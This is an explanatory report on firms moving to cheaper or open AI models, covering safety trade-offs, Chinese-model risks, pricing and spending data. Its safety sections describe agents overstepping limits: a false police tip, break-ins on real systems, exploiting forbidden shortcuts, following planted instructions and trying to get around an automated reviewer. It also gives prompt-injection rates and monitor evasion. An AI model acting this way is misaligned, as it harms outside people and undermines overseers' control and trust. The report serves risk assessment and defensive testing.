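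Mild quantization seems to do less harm. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested compressed versions of several open models on eight measures, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Four-bit versions were about as trustworthy as the originals, but three-bit versions were significantly worse, and their scores on ordinary tasks didn't reveal the loss. The models were from 2023, and results may differ for larger ones. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at eight bits and checked the effect of quantization only on science and mathematics, so its safety results may not apply to a host that runs the model at four bits.

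People with access to the weights can also deliberately remove a model's refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model. A customer who chats with a firm's product can't change the weights, but an employee or intruder with access to the server might be able to.

### Chinese models as a service and as a download

Where a firm's data goes depends on who runs the model. A firm that uses a Chinese company's own service sends its prompts to that company. In 2025 DeepSeek said in its privacy policy that it stored users' personal data on servers in China. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, so a firm can't rely on a contract alone to keep the data private. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Berlin's commissioner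 reported the app to Apple and Google that June for unlawfully transferring personal data to China. Texas banned the app from government devices.

This applies differently to downloaded weights. A model running on a firm's own server without internet access can't send prompts outside the firm. If an American or European company hosts the weights, the firm's contract with that company and local law govern the data. The firm should still check where the host's servers are and whether the host keeps prompts.

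Censorship is harder to avoid, because developers train some of it into the model. CAISI found that DeepSeek's 2025 models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. Later that year, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with official talking points about 26 percent of the time when questioned in Chinese, 7 percent in English and hardly ever in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include such a test, so a firm can't assume that the newer model is better or worse.

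Buyers can change some of this behaviour. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on censored subjects. Most office work never touches these subjects, but mentioning them can affect work that seems unrelated. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 percent of the time ordinarily and 27 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned that the code was for a client in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so hosting the model locally would not have prevented this. The finding covers only R1, which DeepSeek has since replaced.

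A firm's legal exposure from the weights comes mostly from their licence and from how the firm modifies them. Some licences are very permissive, but Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 restricts large resellers. In the European Union, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model can take on some of its developer's duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the usual threshold for this at a third of the computation used to train the original model, far more than ordinary tuning uses. The American agencies that accused six Chinese companies of copying competitors' models did not accuse those companies' customers. A firm that sells to governments has more reason for caution, because its customers may forbid Chinese models however the firm hosts them.

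### The false police tip

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had acted on real websites without permission. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and other press coverage reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

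Large models have done more serious things, so one case doesn't show that small models are worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, a far more capable model than Haiku 4.5, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models, including an early version of Opus 4.6 in one case, broke into real systems. In all four, the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection.

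These counts can't be used to compare the models either. Testers ran the large models on hacking tasks with their cybersecurity filters off, which makes harmful actions more likely, and nobody gave Haiku the same tasks. In tests at its release in October 2025, Haiku 4.5 misbehaved significantly less often than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, according to The Decoder. A good average in testing did not rule out a strange action nine months later, so the firm's own limits on what an agent can submit or send matter with any model.

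### When the cheaper model is safer

In the GPT-5.6 family, the cheapest model, Luna, resisted hijacking best. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. The differences are small, but the larger models were no more resistant.

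Smaller models may also be less persistent or less able to get around a barrier. OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in some very hard hacking problems that was easier than solving the problem but still took substantial effort. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit it in 59.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7 percent, while none of the GPT-6 models tried. In another test, OpenAI left a message board with improper instructions where agents could find it. GPT-6 Sol carried out the forbidden action in 11 percent of the runs in which it found the board, and GPT-6 Luna never did, though Luna found the board in only 76 percent of runs, compared with at least 96 percent for the others. But Luna was the only GPT-6 model that tried to get around a refusal by Codex's automatic reviewer, which checks risky commands. It never succeeded.

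Haiku 5.5 scored low on secret side tasks for similar reasons. It often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts. When the monitor could read the models' reasoning, both Haiku and Opus almost always failed. A model that is bad at hiding things is easier to supervise, but this advantage could shrink as cheap models become more capable.

A model's generation often matters more than its size for resisting attacks. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Haiku 4.5 within 15 attempts 83.2 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent for Haiku 5.5. OpenAI reports 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra on a Gray Swan benchmark with the same 15-attempt limit. Anthropic and OpenAI may have used different attacks and settings, so these figures don't show whether Haiku 5.5 or Astra resists attacks better. Still, a firm that switches from a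 strong model released last year to a cheap one released this autumn may well become harder to attack.

### Checks before and after the switch

A firm should test the old and new models side by side, because it may not notice many of its current protections until it loses them. The tests should use the firm's own harness, permissions and instructions, and the exact model version, precision and host it plans to use.

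To test for hijacking, the firm can place harmless commands in copies of the emails and documents its agent normally reads, and count how often the agent obeys. It needs to run many tests because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 20 attempts at the GPT-5.6 rates would succeed at least once 54 percent of the time against Sol and 45 percent against Luna. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21 percent, at least one would succeed 4 percent of the time. Even if the agent obeyed none of 300 test commands, the firm could conclude only that the true rate is probably below 1 percent.

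A firm also learns less from repeated attempts within one run than from the same number of attempts in separate runs. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, in 100 runs of 500 emails each, 166 of which were attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent, this result would rule out a success rate above about 0.02 percent per attack. If each run counts as a single trial, it rules out only a failure rate above about 3 percent per run.

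To test refusals, the firm needs two sets of requests, some that the model should refuse and some that sound risky but are legitimate. A model that refuses everything would pass the first set but be useless. A hospital, for example, should check that the new model still answers its doctors' questions about overdoses.

Firms should test agents in a copy of their own systems, where the agents can make mistakes safely. Staff should compare the log with the agent's final report and count the payments, deletions and messages that nobody approved, as well as any work the agent claimed to have done but hadn't. They should run the test with and without the rules on asking for approval, because those rules cut unintended outcomes by more than half for every GPT-5.6 model.

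After the switch, the firm should start with narrow permissions and widen them gradually if the logs show no problems. An agent that can draft a payment but not send it can't lose money on its own, whichever model runs it. The firm should repeat the tests whenever it tunes the model, the provider releases a new version, or a host changes the precision or its filters. It should also keep the old model available for a while, so that it can switch back and keep working if a safety problem makes it lose trust in the new one.

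## What firms have done and what happened to their bills

Executives at several companies have said how much they saved by moving work to cheaper models. They are describing their own decisions, and their figures measure different things.

| Company | Who gave the figures | What the company did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Uday Kiran Medisetty, engineer | Changed default settings, caching and model choice | Cost per session down 52 percent, total spending about flat since April |
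| Pinterest | William Ready, chief executive | Trained open models further on its own data | Less than 8 percent of the cost per transaction of comparable closed models |
| AT&T | An executive | Sent some work to open models through a router | Some tasks up to 56 percent cheaper, quality down 2 percent |
| Lindy | Flo Crivello, chief executive | Moved all traffic to DeepSeek V4 | "10x cheaper", saving millions of dollars |
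| Tinder | Vinay Kuruvila, chief technology officer | Began moving some users' requests to open models | No saving reported |

### What the company figures measure

Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. According to Watkins, a coding agent had spread to 5,000 engineers at $500 to $2,000 each per month, which comes to $2.5 million to $10 million a month. Medisetty reports that weekly users grew sevenfold and weekly agent requests 9.4-fold from February to August, but total spending has been fairly stable since April.

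The 52 percent fall comes from using the same model more economically, not from switching models. Medisetty's team held one model fixed when it calculated the figure, because each new model changes how much work an agent does per session. Uber set reasoning effort to medium by default, had agents summarise their history at 400,000 tokens even on models that accept a million, and showed engineers the running cost of each session. The fall is measured from a peak in June, in data that begin only at the end of May.

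With the model held fixed, the cost per request fell by 34 percent, which would pay for only about 1.5 times as many requests on the same budget. Unless most of the growth in requests came before April, something else must have offset the rest of it. Sellers' price cuts probably helped, as did Uber's decision to use a weaker, cheaper model by default for the helpers that its agents start. Gergely headed his account "AI costs down 50%", but the total bill did not fall by half. He thinks open models helped most, while Medisetty mostly credits cutting wasted tokens.

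Uber's technology chief, quoted by Fortune (2026), said costs fell "not because we've restricted access". That is only partly true, since engineers need a manager's approval to move to a higher tier. They also receive warnings at 50, 80 and 100 percent of their expected spending.

Ready gave Pinterest's figure on an earnings call. It compares the cost of the open models with what comparable closed models would cost, so it doesn't measure how much Pinterest's own bill fell. He didn't say whether it includes the cost of training the models.

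The AT&T figure has changed the most in retelling. The executive told The Information that the costs of some advanced tasks, such as coding, fell by as much as 56 percent after the company began using a router. Gergely reported this as a 56 percent cut in AT&T's AI bill. If those tasks made up 40 percent of the bill and all of them reached the maximum saving, the bill would fall by about 22 percent. AT&T's programmers still use the best models to write code and use open models for lighter work, such as summarising code submitted by colleagues.

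AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40 percent of its AI work on open models, with a target of 70 percent within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

The same article reports that Tinder expected in January to spend about $1 million a year on AI, but by July was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. Kuruvila said he didn't want to see another tenfold rise. Rising bills like these are why firms switch, but Tinder's example doesn't yet show what they gain by switching.

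Lindy made the most complete change. It sells AI assistants that manage email and calendars. Crivello said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that Lindy's Anthropic bill had exceeded its payroll for more than two dozen employees. Crivello gave no measure of quality before and after the move. Lindy's tasks are mostly short, and cheap models come closest to the best ones on short tasks.

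Of the five companies, only AT&T gave a figure for lost quality, and none of the executives described going back to a more expensive model. This is weak evidence that switches usually work, because a firm that tries a cheap model and drops it has little reason to announce it. Mesa found that models with low token prices made its code reviews more expensive, which is one of the few public counterexamples.

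### Spending across many firms

The payments company Ramp sees what its customers pay AI companies. The table gives the median monthly spending per employee for three groups of them. The July figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and its September sequel, and the October figures come from Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

| Group of firms | July 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
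|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent of spenders | $7,976 | $10,200 | +28% |
| Top 10 percent | $650 | $801 | +23% |
| Median firm | $11.95 | $16.32 | +37% |

In August the median figure for the top 1 percent of firms fell by 9.7 percent, to $7,205. Gergely read this as a sign that large users were learning to economise. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) was more cautious, because the median for such a small group varies a lot and many engineers take holidays in August. Ramp had also just raised its July estimate from about $7,400 as late transactions came in, and without that revision the fall would have been under 3 percent. By October the top firms were spending more than ever.

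Total spending rose much less. In *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, says August and September were the first months in which businesses used more tokens without spending more on them. In October total AI spending rose by 1.65 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the 28 percent rise since July at the heaviest spenders, though a median can rise when a few firms spend more while bigger ones cut back. In Ramp's data, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of those businesses are technology and finance companies backed by venture capital.

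The remaining firms still mostly buy small amounts. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now republishes Ramp's numbers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but that figure covers only the businesses in Ramp's data.

Estimates of how much work still runs on the strongest models differ widely. Arvind Jain, chief executive of Glean, which sells AI search and assistants to companies, put it at about 95 percent of enterprise use in June, as Hong reported for the Korean outlet DigitalToday. Ramp found that Opus, Fable and Sol supplied less than 45 percent of its customers' tokens at the start of July, a peak of 53 percent in August and 45 percent in early September. Jain's estimate and Ramp's July figure are only weeks apart, so they can't both be right about the same firms. Jain published no data,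 and he may have been thinking of large companies that buy through other channels. Ramp's customers are probably quicker than most to try something new.

The strongest models do better when measured by spending. Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in October, up from 67.7 percent in September.

### How far open models have spread

Open models appear widely used in some data and little used in others. A Citi note cited by Inside Retail found that they processed 65 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in June, up from 34 percent in January. On a similar gateway run by the software company Vercel, their share rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August. Yet Ramp found that in August only 6.4 percent of firms that spend on AI paid for a platform offering open models, up from 4.5 percent in January.

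Part of the explanation is that a gateway's figures leave out firms that buy directly from a frontier seller, as Tunguz acknowledged of OpenRouter. Ramp's proxy is also imperfect, because it counts firms that use the platforms only for closed models and misses firms such as Pinterest that run open models in their own cloud.

Open models' share of tokens also overstates their share of spending. The Citi note put the price of Chinese models at as little as 18 cents per million tokens and that of top models at $4 on average. If open models had 65 percent of the tokens at 18 cents and closed models had the rest at $4, open models would collect about 8 percent of the spending. That is a low estimate, since 18 cents is the bottom of the range.

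Ramp's customers have mainly moved to cheaper American models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, often because the firm made one of them the default. A typical firm that switched chose a cheaper model from the seller it already used. Ramp doesn't think that open or Chinese models explain the weak growth in spending.

Surveys mostly record intentions. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, three-quarters of executives expected their technology budgets to rise this year, and nearly half expected rises of 10 percent or more. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a November 2025 survey of 495 American decision-makers that put Anthropic at 40 percent of corporate spending on language models. Menlo Ventures, which ran that survey, is an investor in Anthropic.

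### Why bills rise while prices fall

A bill is a price multiplied by a quantity. If the price of a token falls by 90 percent, spending rises only if the firm uses more than ten times as many tokens. Economists describe the response with the price elasticity of demand, written ε here, which is roughly the percentage rise in use for each 1 percent fall in price. If ε stays constant, then:

> new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − ε)

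For a 90 percent price cut, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity | Tokens used | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | Falls by 68% |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 16 times as many | Rises by 58% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | Rises to 3.2 times |

Firms almost always use more tokens when the price falls, so growth in use alone doesn't show whether their bills went up or down. Bills rise if the price elasticity of demand is above one in absolute value and fall if it is below one.

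Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) give the best-known estimate of how use responds to price in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. Several hosts often sell the same open-weight model and change their prices on different days. By comparing hosts from day to day, the researchers estimated an elasticity just above one for a given model from a given host, meaning that a 1% price cut raised use by slightly more than 1%. Some of that increase came from customers switching from rival hosts, which doesn't add to total use. The elasticity of the whole market should therefore be lower, and the researchers concluded that price cuts were unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

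They also warn that they could not fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. A firm can redesign its work around cheaper AI over a year or two but not in a day, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher. Two of the four economists work at Microsoft and one partly at Amazon. Both companies sell access to models, though a finding of modest elasticity does little to favor either.

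*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, with firms paying high prices for important work while hobbyists favor cheap models. It also found that some very cheap and fast models drew so many new uses that people used more tokens in total.

A newer version of the first study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), suggests why bills may not fall when prices do. It estimates that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen about a thousandfold, and that open models are some 90 percent cheaper than comparable closed ones. But the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year, according to a passage quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Firms were spending part of the saving on better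 models.

In October the average price that Ramp's customers paid fell by about 21 percent and their AI spending rose by 1.65 percent, so they must have used about 29 percent more tokens. That implies a price elasticity of roughly 1.1. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that paid token use rose 79 percent in November while the average price fell 39 percent and spending rose 8 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 1.2. EconoTimes doesn't name the source of its data. Both estimates probably overstate the effect of price, because AI use was growing anyway and because switching to cheap models itself lowers the average price.

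That last problem affects every token price index. Silicon Data's index fell by 54 percent between late May and October, from $2.07 to less than $1 per million tokens, and Ramp's fell by 48 percent from its February peak. Sellers cut their prices, but firms also switched to cheaper models and agents used more cached input. Suppose an agent on GPT-6.2 Astra reads a million fresh tokens at $8 and four million cached ones at 40 cents per million. The bill is $9.60, an average of $1.92 per million. If a longer job makes the agent reread 19 million cached tokens instead of four million, the average price falls by 59 percent to $0.78 and the bill rises by 63 percent to $15.60, even though list prices haven't changed.

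Watkins gives the same arithmetic for whole tasks. If the price of a unit of AI work falls from a dollar to 10 cents, but a job that took one unit now takes 50 because an agent does it, the cost goes from $1 to $5. Changes in billing have also pushed firms over budget. BlueRock's chief executive told Reuters that the startup's customers reported going over budget by 20 to 30 percent when sellers moved from flat subscriptions to charging by use. According to Fortune (2026), Gartner expects the cost of running the most advanced models to fall by 90 percent between 2025 and 2030. It doesn't expect this to make corporate AI cheaper, because agents use more tokens and sellers will keep part of the savings.

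### What keeps buyers at the frontier

Most of the money still goes on programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. A small lead in ability is worth most in coding, because mistakes build up over long tasks and skilled people are expensive. Jon Gordner, whose startup Comment.io makes a document editor for programmers and AI agents, told NPR that a cheaper model isn't worth having if his team must spend "two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes". The same is true of security design, where a flaw can cost far more than the model that would have avoided it.

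Another of Gordner's reasons was the low price of monthly subscriptions, which may not last. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI sell them at a loss to attract customers, so a small team can use frontier models for much less than the list price. When that ends, he expects to look seriously at Chinese and open models.

Security can be a reason to avoid cheaper models or to adopt them. Analysts told Reuters that worries about the security of Chinese models would hold back large companies, especially in sensitive industries. Watkins adds that a regulated firm needs somebody to sign for the model's compliance, and free weights don't come with anyone to do that. But Digital Realty, a data-centre company, runs open-weight models on its own systems so that customer data never reaches an outside frontier model.

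Inertia also helps the incumbents. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others gave one model over 90 percent of their work.

Ramp concluded that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached the upper limit of what businesses would pay for AI. A month after its release, Fable made up only 6 percent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of what they spent there. GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half the price, made up 25 percent of their OpenAI tokens. But a month is a short time for companies to test and adopt a model, and Anthropic already sold Opus, which was good enough for most buyers. Fable's slow start may be due to Opus as much as to a limit on what firms will pay.

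### What could make cheap models scarcer

Much of the cheap supply depends on a few Chinese developers. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, and sellers of frontier models are trying to stop competitors from training models on their outputs. Either measure could delay new open models or make them weaker. Firms could still run weights they have already downloaded, and American hosts could still serve them, so a firm that switched to DeepSeek V4 could keep using it. But it might have to wait longer for the next improvement while frontier models kept getting better.

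Buyers who want cheap models without the political risk can use open models from Mistral in France, or from Nvidia, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab in the United States. Kharazian told NPR that he is pessimistic about the Chinese models because he expects American companies to match them.

Hardware costs could matter sooner. Rental prices rose 6.7 percent in November for Nvidia's H100 chips and 10.9 percent for the newer B200, according to EconoTimes. Hosts of open-weight models have thin margins, so they can absorb little of such increases. Companies that own their chips or have long contracts would be affected later.

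### The price war and frontier revenue

Frontier companies have answered cheap competition by cutting their own prices. On September 22, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna at half the cost of the previous versions for its top business customers, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. Mills (2026) pointed out in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that xAI had launched Grok 4.7 only a day earlier with price as its selling point, and that the new releases wiped out much of its advantage. Anthropic also cancelled a price increase for Sonnet 5, from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15, planned for September.

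OpenAI and Anthropic also sell cheap models, so a customer who switches to a cheaper model often stays with the same company but pays it less. From September to October, Ramp's customers increased their spending on OpenAI's tokens by 2.1 percent and on Anthropic's by 0.5 percent.

A seller that cuts its price can keep its revenue steady and still have less left for training. Suppose it charges $10 for tokens that cost $3 to produce, which leaves $7 towards training the next model. If it halves the price to $5 and costs stay the same, only $2 is left. Twice the volume would restore its revenue, but it would need 3.5 times the volume to earn the same amount for training. If its running costs halved as well, twice the volume would be enough. Whether revenue can pay for training therefore depends on how fast running costs fall, which the companies rarely disclose.

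Anthropic's filings for its planned stock market listing show an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Revenue was still rising, but growth had slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The $5 billion of short-term computing was almost nine times the size of the loss, so cheap rivals can't be the main cause of the loss. Price cuts made in the price war did reduce revenue growth, by about $600 million according to an AI-written summary, on the website SnipVote, of a TechCrunch report on the filing. If that is right, the reduction was about 3.5 percent of the quarter's revenue.

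Kharazian has become more doubtful about the frontier companies during the year. In April, Ramp's *Three things ‘experts’ got wrong about AI* (2026) listed AI becoming a commodity among the predictions that had failed. By August he wrote that businesses were reaching their limit on AI spending. He argues that the frontier companies depend on a small group of heavy users whose engineering budgets have stopped growing quickly, while prices keep falling. He also expects a third large competitor. In October, 6.3 percent of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, which sells Grok, up 2.2 percentage points in a month.

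Other analysts expect growth in use to outweigh the fall in prices. Citadel Securities told clients that falling token prices were increasing use enough to raise total spending, and Morgan Stanley argued that cheap Chinese models enlarge the market for computing. That would help chipmakers and data centres more than OpenAI or Anthropic, since other companies may run the models. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) makes the case for the frontier companies, arguing that buyers want the most finished work per dollar and will pay extra for a model that needs fewer attempts.

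New uses could also increase AI spending. Customer service and support teams made up 13.3 percent of the spending that Ramp could classify in October, compared with 0.8 percent in June. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian 2026) describes image and video generation, which cost far more than text, as a second source of growth. But Kharazian thinks customer service is well suited to cheap, fast models, so growth there may not reach the expensive models whose revenue pays for most research.

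Anthropic can afford to wait for a while. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year and has $131 billion on hand. Mowshowitz considers it profitable and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. But its commitments to buy computing power now total $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic can meet them only if its sales grow several-fold, or if it can delay or resell some of the capacity.
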